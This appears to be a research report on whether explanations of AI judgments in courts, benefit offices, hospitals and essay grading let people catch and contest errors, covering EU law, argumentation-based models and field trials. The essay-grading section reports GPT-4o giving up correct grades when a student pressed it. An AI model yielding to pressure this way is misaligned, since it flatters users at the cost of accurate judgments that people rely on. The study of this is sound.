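This test is generous because an explanation gets credit if any change to the facts it cites would work, even one it never proposes. A stricter test applied the advice exactly as written. Arunkumar V asked three of the smaller models to tell the person what would need to change, and their advice led to approval in only 17% to 21% of explanations. When 13 models addressed their explanations to the applicant, the figure ranged from 8% to 56%.

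Rating the explanations for correctness would not have revealed the problem. Three language models graded the explanations and gave 84% to 89% of them a 4 or 5 out of 5 for the correctness of their reasons, but those scores barely distinguished useful explanations from useless ones. The best grader, GPT-6 Luna, distinguished them almost perfectly when asked instead whether acting on the explanation would work.

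Asking for every applicable rule helped all 14 open models that had scored below 90%. Three small models did best when Arunkumar V gave them the program's full list of reasons, and 95% of their explanations then made approval possible. An agency that decides by fixed rules can do the same because it already has such a program.

Incomplete reasons also undermine a challenge. Suppose the housing agency overvalued the family's assets and cited only those assets, although its decision also relied on the home. The family could prove the error and still lose because of the home. If the agency was wrong about the home as well, the family would not have known to bring evidence about it.

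The cases were artificial combinations of facts, so the percentages are not failure rates for real benefit offices. Other language models, rather than applicants, read the explanations. A real applicant might phone the office and ask whether anything else was blocking their claim.

### What European law requires

European law gives people some rights to have automated decisions explained and to challenge them. *Article 22 Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, part of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists exceptions for decisions that the person has expressly consented to, that are necessary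 for a contract, or that are authorised by law. If the decision relies on consent or a contract, the organisation must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

In *The right to contest automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation*, Bayamlioğlu interprets this right as a due process rule, which implies that people must learn enough about a decision to challenge it. The GDPR article itself doesn't set out how a challenge should work.

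The word "solely" could exclude many of the judgments discussed here, because a clerk or doctor makes the final decision. But the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) reads the article broadly. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions* explains that the court's 2023 SCHUFA ruling held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning might apply to a model's verdicts if a reviewer approves nearly everything the model recommends. But the ruling was about credit scores, so it is uncertain whether it extends to courts or hospitals.

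In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), case C-203/22, the CJEU went further on explanations. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The central requirement, quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, is to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data.

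A company cannot avoid this just by calling the information a trade secret. It must give the disputed material to a court or supervisory authority, which decides what the person may see, as Arthur Cox's briefing of the same title (2025) explains.

The words "actually applied" seem to require faithful explanations. A bank that uses a simple scoring formula can meet this requirement, but one that asks one language model for a verdict and another to justify it may struggle, because the justification may have little to do with how the first model reached the verdict. The ruling did not concern language models, however, and courts may accept a description of the data, instructions and checks that the bank used.

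Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already entitles people to much of the evidence they recommend, including the chance to submit altered data and see the result. This is their interpretation of the law, and it would have to be tested in a dispute over an actual decision. Stewart notes that the SCHUFA ruling did not address whether people may test a system at all.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who are able to stay alert to the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 86 gives a person seriously affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems the right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This addresses the first of Stewart's five points, but it does not by itself give the person evidence or a reversal.

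An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 14, to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

### Correcting the arguments behind a verdict

When a challenge succeeds, somebody still has to change the judgment. With an ordinary chatbot, the reviewer can only object and see how it responds. Argumentative language models, such as ArgEval, offer a more controlled way to make the change. They use a fixed formula to compute the verdict from arguments with strengths between 0 and 1, so a user can change an argument and see exactly how the result changes.

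A common formula is DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". It first combines all the supporting arguments into one number, S, and all the opposing ones into another, A. Each is

1 − (1 − v₁) × (1 − v₂) × …

where v₁, v₂ and so on are the strengths of the individual arguments. With a single argument, the result is just its strength. The claim has a starting score, b, often 0.5, and the formula moves it up or down:

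- If S is larger, the verdict is b + (1 − b) × (S − A).
- If A is larger, the verdict is b − b × (A − S).
- If they are equal, the verdict stays at b.

Suppose the claim in the debt case is that the company sued in time, and a final score above 0.5 means "Satisfied". The supporting argument, which the model scores at 0.8, is that the complaint dates the last payment to December 2022. The opposing argument, scored at 0.6, is that the account statement shows no payment after March 2019. The final score is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.6, so the tool outputs "Satisfied".

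The clerk thinks a complaint is weak evidence beside a sworn statement and cuts the complaint's strength to 0.3. The opposing side is now stronger, and the verdict becomes 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.35, so this one change reverses a wrong verdict.

In another file, the same change would do harm. Suppose the account statement stops in March 2019 because the original bank sold the debt then, and the debtor did pay the new owner in December 2022. The arguments and their strengths could be identical, but "Satisfied" would be right. A clerk who distrusted the complaint would again get 0.35 and overturn a correct verdict. The formula gives the same result in both files because it does not depend on which document is true.

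It also gives extra weight to repeated arguments. If somebody enters the weakened argument three times in different words, the three copies combine to 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.66. The verdict rises to 0.53, and the tool returns "Satisfied" again. A real system would need to check for duplicates.

The clerk could instead leave the 0.8 alone and add an objection, for example that nobody swore to the date in the complaint. An objection with a strength of 0.625 lowers the argument to 0.3, so it has the same effect on the verdict as changing the number directly. Adding an objection seems better for a court because the next reader can see the reason and disagree with it, while a lower number doesn't show why somebody changed it.

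People can also work backwards from the answer they want. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that adjusts how much each argument counts until the verdict reaches a score the user has chosen. It worked well on artificial networks of arguments. The method is useful for film recommendations, one of the paper's examples, because the viewer's taste is the standard. In a debt case, it would give the clerk whatever verdict the clerk already believed in, along with arguments to support it.

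The displayed arguments determine the verdict, so researchers often describe these explanations as faithful by construction. This is true of the arithmetic, but the strengths are numbers that a language model gives when asked, and the formula doesn't show why the complaint got 0.8 rather than 0.4.

### Tests of correction

The most detailed test used ArgEval, the brain tumour system. Dejl and colleagues created 360 short patient descriptions by combining four ages, three results of a genetic test, five levels of general fitness, three tumour locations and two sexes. The system scored nine treatments for each patient. The reference answers came from rules that a cancer specialist had helped to write and had reviewed.

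The researchers picked a version of the system with middling accuracy and looked at one elderly patient, for whom it had ranked surgery and a long course of radiotherapy too high. They slightly lowered the strengths of the arguments for the long course and raised those against it, until its score fell just below 0.5. The system had ranked surgery too high because it contained the right objections but failed to apply them to a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain, so the researchers clarified the descriptions it used to read patient records.

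These changes corrected the ranking for that patient. Across all 360 patients, the share of treatment scores that matched the reference answers rose from 80.1% to 87.8%, a net gain of about 250 of the 3,240 scores.

This is good evidence that one correction can improve many later cases, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers built the system, knew the right answer and chose the error to fix. The patients were also very similar. A third had tumours in the thalamus, and each had a counterpart who differed only in sex. The improved version barely beat the same language model asked directly for a score, which matched 87.7%.

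The published result is a net figure, so it doesn't show how many correct scores the changes made wrong. The scoring was also lenient, since any score from 0.25 to 0.75 counted as a match when the reference answer was "maybe recommended". Dejl and colleagues left tests with users to future work.

*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) describes a related program, a public website that answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether Ukraine will join the EU before 2030. Users can move a slider to change the strength of an argument, add arguments, or upload documents for the model to draw on. They can also object in a chat window, and the program may turn the objection into a new argument. The three-page paper demonstrates these functions but reports no study of whether people use them well.

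The essay-grading system CAELF, presented in *My Grade is Wrong!* (Hong, Cai and colleagues, 2024), comes closer to a dispute between a person and a model. Hong, Cai and colleagues worried that chatbots give in too easily. In their example, a student insists that an essay deserves a higher grade, and the model agrees although its first grade was right.

CAELF has two language models discuss each essay, one inclined to praise and the other to criticise. A third model identifies which arguments attack each other, and a program selects a consistent set that contains a counterargument to each attack on it. Unlike DF-QuAD, this method does not use argument strengths. When a student objects, the models discuss the objection, and any new arguments enter the calculation.

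The researchers graded 500 essays on four criteria and had ChatGPT play a student who disputed every grade, whether it was right or wrong. The table compares CAELF with GPT-4o, which graded without the argument system.

| Criterion | Right grades kept, CAELF / GPT-4o | Wrong grades corrected, CAELF / GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Issue | 80.2% / 49.1% | 57.6% / 42.5% |
| Evidence | 91.9% / 47.6% | 39.3% / 14.4% |
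| Position | 88.1% / 61.8% | 51.1% / 31.3% |
| Conclusion | 75.7% / 29.1% | 22.9% / 23.4% |

When challenged, GPT-4o changed a correct grade about half the time or more on three of the four criteria. CAELF kept most of its correct grades and usually fixed more of its wrong ones than GPT-4o did, so it was not just keeping every grade.

However, the exact rates are doubtful because they don't fit the accuracy figures in the same table. On "issue", 48.4% of CAELF's first grades were right. If it kept 80.2% of those and corrected 57.6% of the others, 68.5% should have been right after the challenge, but the reported figure is 51.0%. CAELF still has the higher reported accuracy after a challenge on all four criteria, for example 62.8% against 40.2% on "conclusion", so the general result may well hold if the rates are recalculated.

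GPT-4o is also an old model by now, and newer ones may give in less often.

In the essay study, four coders graded the essays to produce the reference answers and later rated samples of the feedback, but no people took part as students. The coders found CAELF's feedback more accurate and more useful for improvement than the other models' feedback.

| Test | Who challenged or corrected the judgment | Other people involved |
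| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice in refusals | A program applied the advice | The author checked how the facts were extracted from 200 explanations |
| ArgEval | The researchers, for one patient | A cancer specialist advised on the reference answers |
| ArgLLM-App | Nobody, since the paper only demonstrates the program | None reported |
| Essay grading | ChatGPT, playing a student | Four coders graded essays and rated feedback |

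None of these tests measured whether people who were not told the right answer would correct wrong judgments and leave right ones alone. A real student would probably accept many grades, including some that were too low, and would be unlikely to dispute a grade that was too high. ChatGPT objected to every grade, so its objections cannot reproduce that pattern.

ArgEval's 360 patients would be a practical starting point. Researchers could show cancer specialists some right and some wrong recommendations, with or without the arguments, and let them change whatever they thought was wrong. The reference answers already exist, so a program could count how many scores each doctor corrected and how many correct scores for other patients the same changes made wrong.

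## Field trials and evidence from everyday use

Two large randomized trials have tested language models in real courts and clinics. Both measured how fast people worked and what they thought of the tool, but neither measured how often the model was wrong, so they provide little evidence on whether users noticed its mistakes. Some evidence about mistakes comes from two US court rulings that judges had to withdraw.

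### JudgeGPT in Pakistan's trial courts

Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) describe JudgeGPT, a chatbot they built with the country's judiciary to help trial judges with research and drafting. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. For each question, JudgeGPT searches about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes and gives the model the ten best-matching passages. It cites these passages in footnotes, which the judge can open to check the answer.

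The trial enrolled 1,559 volunteers from 118 district courts, about half of Pakistan's trial judges, and randomly assigned them to three groups.

| Group | Judges | Start of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| JudgeGPT and a course on using it | 1,197 | March 2024, September 2024 or February 2025 |
| JudgeGPT and a general course on law and technology | 180 | February 2025 |
| General course only | 182 | February 2025 |

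The first group is so large because the judicial academy wanted more judges to take the targeted course, which included practice in checking citations. Comparing the first two groups separates the effect of this course from that of access to the tool. The course greatly increased use. After 40 weeks, judges who had taken it had sent more than 200 prompts each, while those with access and the general course had sent fewer than 50.

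The researchers drew on surveys of the judges, official court statistics, about 4,000 opinions that the judges submitted, and JudgeGPT's own logs. They registered their plan in advance, but it described about 800 judges in two groups and did not list the number of cases resolved as an outcome. They explain that some of the court data became available only later.

### The 6.3% estimate

In the median district, about 20% of judges had started the targeted course in March 2024. Mehmood and colleagues estimate that this level of exposure led to 1,848 more resolved cases a year, or 6.3% of the average district's total.

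For this estimate, the researchers compared changes across districts with different shares of judges who had started in March. They did not compare the three groups in the table, because the court statistics ended in December 2024, before the two smaller groups had started. The share depended partly on how many judges in each district had volunteered, and districts with more volunteers might have improved anyway. The researchers found no significant differences between the districts beforehand, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

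The size of the effect is also hard to believe. If the trained judges alone produced the gain, each would have had to resolve about 32% more cases with the help of roughly five prompts a week. The number of cases closed nationally also rose by half, from 3.3 million in 2023 to 5.0 million in 2024, so a lot else was changing in the courts. The summary statistics list a maximum of 48 for the share of trained judges, although a share cannot exceed 1. An alternative analysis based on the number of trained judges also found an increase, but it was only borderline significant with all the controls included. JudgeGPT may well have saved time, but the 6.3% figure is provisional until somebody resolves these problems.

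### Appeals as a sign of correctness

Appeals fell by about 0.17 per 1,000 resolved cases at median exposure, from an average of 19.4. The fall could easily be due to chance (p = 0.082, or 0.46 after one of the corrections for testing several outcomes). The result is mildly reassuring, because appeals would probably have risen if judges had resolved more cases by deciding them so carelessly that many rulings were obviously bad.

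A smaller rise in errors could go unnoticed. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rulings are wrong, and people appeal 20% of the wrong ones and 1% of the right ones. That produces 19.5 appeals. Now suppose an AI tool raises the number of wrong rulings to 60 but makes them better written, so that people appeal only 15% of them. Appeals drop to 18.4 even though errors have risen by a fifth.

Appeals also take money and time, so many people with good grounds never file one. If the additional cases were simple ones that nobody would contest, the appeal rate would fall without any improvement in the rulings. The share of appeals that succeed would be more informative, but Mehmood and colleagues expect to wait several years for meaningful figures.

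The researchers also had a language model compare opinions that the same judge wrote before and after the training. It chose the later opinion in about 59% of comparisons for judges with JudgeGPT and the targeted course, and in 42% for the control group, but this difference was borderline significant at best. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's choices about 71% of the time, nearly as often as with each other (73%). The chosen opinion may still reach the wrong result, however clear and well organised it is.

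### What the chat logs leave out

Judges who took the targeted course asked JudgeGPT to improve or summarise text more often, and asked fewer open-ended legal questions, which the course had warned were especially likely to produce invented answers. This probably prevented some errors by steering judges away from risky requests rather than by helping them catch wrong answers.

In about a fifth of the prompts, judges asked the tool to choose an outcome, supply the reasoning or write an opinion with little guidance. One judge asked whether a man accused of smuggling was entitled to bail.

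The researchers classified the conversations using only the judges' prompts, not the replies. They do not report how many answers were wrong or how often judges opened a footnote. Every judge with access got the same kind of citations, so the trial cannot show whether the citations made any difference. The platform kept the conversations, so lawyers could still check a random sample of replies for mistakes and, where they can identify the case, see whether a mistake reached the ruling.

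### A chatbot before the specialist

In many Chinese hospitals, patients see a specialist without a referral, so the doctor starts with almost no information. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested whether a chatbot called PreA could provide more. It interviewed patients on a phone for about three and a half minutes, then wrote a report with their history, suggested tests and up to three possible diagnoses, with evidence for and against each. Its designers chose this format partly to keep doctors from fixing on the first idea.

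The trial ran from February to April 2025 at two hospitals, and the final analysis included 111 specialists and 2,069 patients. The researchers randomly assigned patients to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or not use it.

| Outcome | PreA alone | No PreA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of consultation | 3.14 minutes | 4.41 minutes |
| Doctors' rating of the report's value for care, out of 5 | 3.69 | 1.73 |
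| Patients' rating of ease of communication, out of 5 | 3.99 | 3.44 |

Help from staff made no significant difference. The time saved is impressive, since doctors spent only about 15 seconds reading each report. The doctors' ratings are less impressive than they look because the report for patients without PreA contained only their age and sex.

Consultations may have been shorter because the chatbot had already asked the routine questions, and also because doctors accepted its suggestion and stopped looking for alternatives. The trial did not establish which patients ended up with the right diagnosis, so its main outcomes cannot be used to distinguish between these explanations.

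### Did doctors copy the chatbot?

Tao and colleagues looked for signs that doctors were adopting PreA's conclusions. They used 876 of the doctors' notes, 576 of them about patients who had used PreA, and trained a program on two thirds of the notes to recognise which patients had used it. On the remaining third, the program's F1 score was 0.57, about the same as tossing a coin would score with this mix of notes. F1 combines the share of PreA notes that the program found with the share of the notes it labelled as PreA that really were.

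The researchers call this "compelling evidence against the direct adoption" of AI-generated content. It is reasonable evidence that doctors did not paste in PreA's text or change their note-taking style much. But the trial was set up to prevent copying. Doctors read the report on the patient's phone and could not easily transfer it to the hospital's computer.

The test would probably miss a doctor who read PreA's diagnosis, accepted it and typed it in the usual shorthand. Patients in all three groups had similar illnesses, so an asthma diagnosis copied from PreA looks the same as one the doctor reached independently. A few wrong diagnoses would also go unnoticed among hundreds of ordinary notes. The researchers compared diagnoses, tests and treatments separately, but only by counting how many of each the doctors recorded.

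Other results suggest that PreA did influence decisions. Of the 111 doctors, 72 rated it useful for clinical decision-making, and 63 of those 72 said they valued its diagnostic suggestions. If the suggestions helped doctors make decisions, they probably affected at least some of those decisions.

PreA's reports and the doctors' notes matched on the diagnosis in 66.7% of cases and disagreed in at most 5.7%. In the rest, the doctor had recorded nothing to compare, so the two agreed in at least 92% of the cases where comparison was possible. PreA may have been right, or doctors may have followed it. Expert raters scored PreA's reports higher than the doctors' notes, but they compared only cases where the two agreed or the doctor had left a blank. This excluded the disagreements, which would have been the best test of who was right.

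A small change to the design would have measured PreA's influence. The control patients could have used the chatbot too, with their reports hidden from the doctor. If diagnoses matched 92% of the visible reports but 80% of the hidden ones, the 12-point gap would be the effect of seeing the report. Experts could check whether the additional matches were mostly right or wrong. The same design would also show whether the interview saves time even when the doctor never reads the report.

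### Two rulings that judges withdrew

Everyday use can reveal errors that go unnoticed in a trial, but usually only if somebody complains. In July 2025, two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained errors introduced through the use of AI. They explained what had happened in letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published that October.

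Judge Neals had refused to dismiss a lawsuit by shareholders of the drug company CorMedix. The company's lawyer wrote to the court that the opinion contained invented quotations and misreported the outcomes of other cases. Neals explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission. Judge Wingate had temporarily blocked a Mississippi law against diversity programmes in public education. The state's lawyers pointed out that the order named people who were not parties to the case and quoted words that were not in the law. A law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft the order. Both judges said the rulings had gone out before their chambers did the usual checks.

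In both cases, the losing side had lawyers who knew the case and had a strong reason to read the ruling closely. The debtor in the default-judgment example has no lawyer and probably never responds, so the same kind of error could stand. The mistakes were also unusually easy to prove, because anyone can look up a quotation and find that it does not exist. If a ruling left out an important document, the error would be harder to spot.

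Two known failures are not enough to estimate how often AI causes errors in rulings. The 2025 survey of federal judges does not provide an estimate either, because it covered AI use and did not check any decisions. Even its estimate of use is uncertain, because 390 of the 502 judges surveyed did not respond. Depending on how many of those judges use AI, the true share of users could in principle be anywhere from about 14% to 91%.

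### The legal risk of overruling AI

A doctor who suspects that the AI is wrong may still hesitate to overrule it for fear of being sued. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes experiments, published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025, in which mock jurors considered malpractice claims against radiologists. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, one group of 652 people and another of 682 read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The researchers varied only what participants learned about the AI.

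The table combines results for the brain bleed from Bettelheim and from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

| What jurors learned | Share who sided with the patient |
| --- | --- |
| The radiologist used no AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
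| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

In the cancer case, 78.7% of jurors sided with the patient when the AI had found the tumour. Fewer blamed the radiologist when told that half of the AI's alarms were false. This is sensible, because a radiologist who investigated every alarm from such a system would send many healthy people for more tests.

These experiments tested only overrides that turned out to be wrong. A radiologist who correctly dismisses a false alarm harms no patient and will rarely face a jury. The legal risk comes mainly from dismissing alarms, so the safest response for the doctor may be to order another scan whenever the AI flags something. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, worries about this kind of "defensive medicine". It would lead doctors to dismiss fewer correct alarms but also to accept more false ones.

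The jurors' reactions do not show that doctors behave this way. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* reports a survey of radiologists who use AI to look for brain bleeds. Only 2 of 65 said that they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression. But a doctor who distrusts an alarm might still order a scan for legal protection. The programs in these studies analyse images and give no arguments for their findings. A fluent explanation in the patient's file might make overruling the AI look even worse in court. Researchers could test this by adding one to the same mock cases.

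A follow-up study suggests that doctors may be better protected from liability if they read a scan before seeing the AI's result. Some mock jurors read about a radiologist who examined the scan once, with the AI's result, and others about one who examined it first without AI and then with it. Both radiologists missed the bleed. Jurors sided with the patient less often when the radiologist had read the scan twice (AJMC, 2026). *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (Penn State Health News, 2026) reports that they were almost 50% more likely to side with the patient after a single reading. Reading twice takes time, but it produces a first answer that researchers can compare with the final one.

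### Records that would reveal errors

With a few additional records, hospitals and courts could learn about errors from their ordinary work. In the debt case, the court would need to keep the following:

| Record | What the court would keep | What it helps to establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First answer | The clerk's verdict before seeing the tool's | Whether the advice changed the clerk's mind |
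| AI advice | The verdict, explanation and quotations on the screen, and the version of the model | What the tool got wrong |
| Final answer | The clerk's decision, with a reason for any disagreement | Whether the error got through, and whether the clerk found its cause |
| Later outcome | The result of an independent check or a successful challenge | Which answer was right |

Asking for a first answer on every file would take too long, but the court could ask for one on a random sample. It could also log the quotations the clerk opened, which takes no extra effort from the clerk.

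In radiology, *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* used 3,902 head scans, each with readings from two radiologists and three AI programs. In 3,517 cases, all five found no bleeding. Experts reviewed the other 385 and confirmed 176 bleeds, including 24 that the first radiologist had missed and at least one program had flagged. The second radiologist caught 16 of those 24. Researchers could count these errors and tell who had caught them only because each reading was recorded separately.

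The study could not count bleeds that both radiologists and all three programs had missed, because nobody reviewed the scans on which they agreed. Similarly, a court that checked only disputed files would never find the wrong "Satisfied" verdicts that its clerks had accepted. Courts therefore need to check a random sample of all files, including those where the clerk and the tool agreed. Hospitals would also need to contact a sample of the patients they had sent home.

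Keeping such records could expose staff to lawsuits. Some hospitals already store AI findings permanently with the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*, and a patient's lawyer could use them to show that a doctor dismissed a correct alarm. The records would also help a doctor show that the system often raised false alarms.

To find out whether the explanations helped, the court would need a comparison as well as records. It could show the verdict with an explanation on a random half of its files and without one on the rest. If the tool is wrong on 7% of requirements, as the Default Assistant was, the court would have to check about 10,000 decisions to reliably detect a fall in overreliance from 40% to 30%. With seven requirements per file, that is roughly 1,400 files. One person could check them in about 330 hours at 14 minutes per file, the time the trained students needed.

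## Why such studies remain rare

A large court could check 1,400 files, but even much smaller experiments on whether explanations help people are rare. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 128 studies with human participants among 18,254 papers on explainable AI, or 0.7%. That figure is almost certainly too low, but better counts also point to a shortage.

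### What the counts include

Suh and colleagues worked with a librarian to search titles and abstracts in Scopus, a large database of research papers. They searched for words such as "explainable" or "interpretable" close to "AI" or "machine learning". They narrowed the results to papers in which "human", "user" or "end-user" came just before a word such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview", which left 253 papers. Three people scored each paper and agreed that 16 were off topic, 109 had no human study and 128 had one.

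The narrower search must have missed many studies. Its word list does not include "study", so it would not match an abstract that uses only the term "user study". It would also miss an abstract reporting that 15 radiologists read scans with and without explanations, or a paper that describes its experiment only in the main text. Suh and colleagues point out that even if the true count were ten times higher, the share would be only 7%.

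The true share could well be that high. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model answer 20 questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 11% of the papers, or about 68, included user studies. That is more than half of Suh and colleagues' total for a decade, from only three conferences in two years. The 11% is uncertain too, because the researchers agreed with the model only 88% of the time when they answered 25 of the questions themselves, and a 12% error rate could badly distort a share this small.

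The 18,254 papers also include some that did not need a human study, such as those that use explanations to make scientific discoveries, which experts can check directly. So it is safest to treat 0.7% as a lower limit.

Reviews of medical AI report more human involvement, though it is not always useful. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues (2026) found that 16 of 61 studies had people read cases or assess the model's output in a structured way. Only one measured trust, and none tested whether the explanations were faithful.

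A 2025 review by Mohamed and colleagues covered 69 studies of explainable AI for cancer. According to Barki, Chouchen and colleagues (2026), in *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics*, the review found that 83% of the studies excluded clinicians and 87% had not rigorously assessed their explanations. Even the 17% that included clinicians may not have tested whether anybody caught an error, since a doctor who helped to design the software would presumably count as involved.

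*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed only studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, and found 51. Almost two thirds of these involved ten clinicians or fewer. Trust was explicitly assessed in 33 studies and ease of understanding also in 33, but only six explicitly tested whether explanations made clinicians more or less likely to accept the AI's mistakes. Two of the six found an improvement, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians accepted the AI's answer in 86% of the cases where researchers had deliberately made it wrong.

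These reviews cover explainable AI in general, and the medical ones mostly concern heat maps. The closest count for language models comes from Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), who used language models to sort 4,609 studies in clinical medicine published between January 2022 and September 2025. Only 1,048 used data from real patients, and 19 of those were prospective randomized trials. The rest used simulated scenarios or exam-style questions. But that count of trials covers any use of a language model, with or without explanations, and would probably exclude experiments with quiz cases, such as Spitzer and colleagues'. Nobody seems to have counted experiments on language models' explanations in particular, or on explanations of any kind in law.

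Human evaluations of medical language models' output often use very small panels. All 21 studies in *Neuro-symbolic LLM Integration in Clinical Medicine* included some human evaluation, in some cases by three to five raters. Of the 24 studies in *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 13 used panels of two to five experts. Such panels usually rate the text, and their ratings cannot show whether a reader would have caught an error in it. Studies outside the clinic can be just as small. Sun had 12 online workers evaluate 120 explanations of verdicts on factual and health claims.

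### What an adequate study costs

Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that machine-learning researchers avoid user studies because they are slow and expensive, but they call this explanation anecdotal. Haas and colleagues give the same reason for the lack of clinicians in the cardiac studies they cite.

Suppose reviewers catch 40% of wrong judgments without explanations, and researchers want to know whether explanations raise this to 60%. They want an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of wrong cases they need in each arm is

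n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.4, p₂ is 0.6 and p is their average, 0.5. This gives about 97. Right judgments don't count towards the 97, because nobody can catch an error in them.

That would be enough if every wrong case went to a different doctor. In practice each doctor reads several, and a careful doctor tends to catch most of them, so four decisions by one doctor carry less information than four by different doctors. If the correlation between one doctor's decisions is 0.2, which is an assumption, and each doctor sees m wrong cases, the number of doctors per arm is

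97 × [1 + (m − 1) × 0.2] / m.

| Wrong cases among each doctor's 20 | Doctors needed per arm |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 97 |
| 2 | 59 |
| 4 | 39 |
| 10 | 28 |

A study of a model that is wrong once in 20 cases needs two and a half times as many doctors as a study of one that is wrong four times in 20. If the model is wrong once in 100 cases, only about one doctor in five will see an error, and the study needs roughly 485 doctors per arm. As models improve, experiments that rely on their natural errors become harder to run, even though the remaining errors may be the ones people are worst at noticing.

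Researchers can avoid this by seeding errors, but the benefit shrinks quickly as they add more. Increasing the wrong cases from four to ten reduces the sample by only 11 doctors per arm, and it makes half the judgments wrong. Doctors would soon notice and start checking everything, which they might not do at work.

Detecting smaller effects requires many more doctors. If each doctor sees four cases that the model got wrong, a study needs about 155 doctors per arm, instead of 39, to detect a rise from 40% to 50% in the share of errors caught. Spitzer and colleagues describe their experiment, with 101 radiologists and 2,020 diagnoses, as substantially larger than related work. But only 23 of those radiologists saw the step-by-step reasoning, and GPT-4 was wrong in only four of the cases each of them reviewed. On the same assumptions, two groups of that size could reliably detect only a rise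 from 40% to about 66%, so a 15-point improvement would probably have looked like no effect.

Recruiting more doctors also doesn't make up for testing too few different errors. If every doctor sees the same four mistakes, the study shows only how doctors respond to those four, and they might all have missed a fifth.

Such studies do not require an extraordinary number of reviewer hours. The law students who checked debt files without the Default Assistant took just under six minutes per file, so 20 files would take each reviewer about two hours. A study with two arms of 39 reviewers each would need 156 hours, and one with two arms of 97 each would need 388. By comparison, Ajmal M. and colleagues spent about 1,000 hours preparing and rating explanations, and did not test any reader's decisions.

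Finding enough reviewers is harder. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a small randomized trial, 4 of the 21 physicians withdrew for lack of time. At that rate, a study that needs complete results from 78 doctors would have to recruit nearly 100.

Cost is therefore a good explanation for why expert studies are small, but a poor one for what they leave out. Of the 51 imaging studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review, 40 did not address, even indirectly, whether clinicians accept wrong AI output, although clinicians had already agreed to take part. Including a few cases with wrong output would have added little expense. A study with ten clinicians could not have measured a modest effect, but several such studies together might have.

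### Disputed answers and outdated models

To seed an error, researchers have to know the right answer, and lawyers and doctors often disagree about it. This disagreement also means that a study needs more cases and reviewers. Suppose a fifth of the verdicts a study labels wrong are actually right, and reviewers reject 15% of right verdicts whether or not they see an explanation. A true rise in the share of errors caught from 40% to 60% would then appear as a rise from 35% to 51%. Detecting it would take about 150 cases labeled wrong per arm instead of 97, or 60 doctors instead of 39.

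Researchers can reduce the problem by using only cases that all the experts agree on, but this leaves out the hard cases, where a good explanation might be most useful. These difficulties may put some researchers off, though there is no direct evidence that they do. Even laboratory researchers who use mathematics problems with undisputed answers often measure only accuracy or trust.

The speed of AI development is another likely reason. Spitzer and colleagues tested a 2024 version of GPT-4, which they called state-of-the-art, but newer models had replaced it by the time the results appeared in 2026. New kinds of systems also emerge. In *Explainable Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Collaco, Prabha and colleagues (2026) searched for medical systems that plan and carry out several steps on their own and also provide explanations. They found nine studies, none of which put a system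 into use with patients and followed the results. Few described how people would supervise the software.

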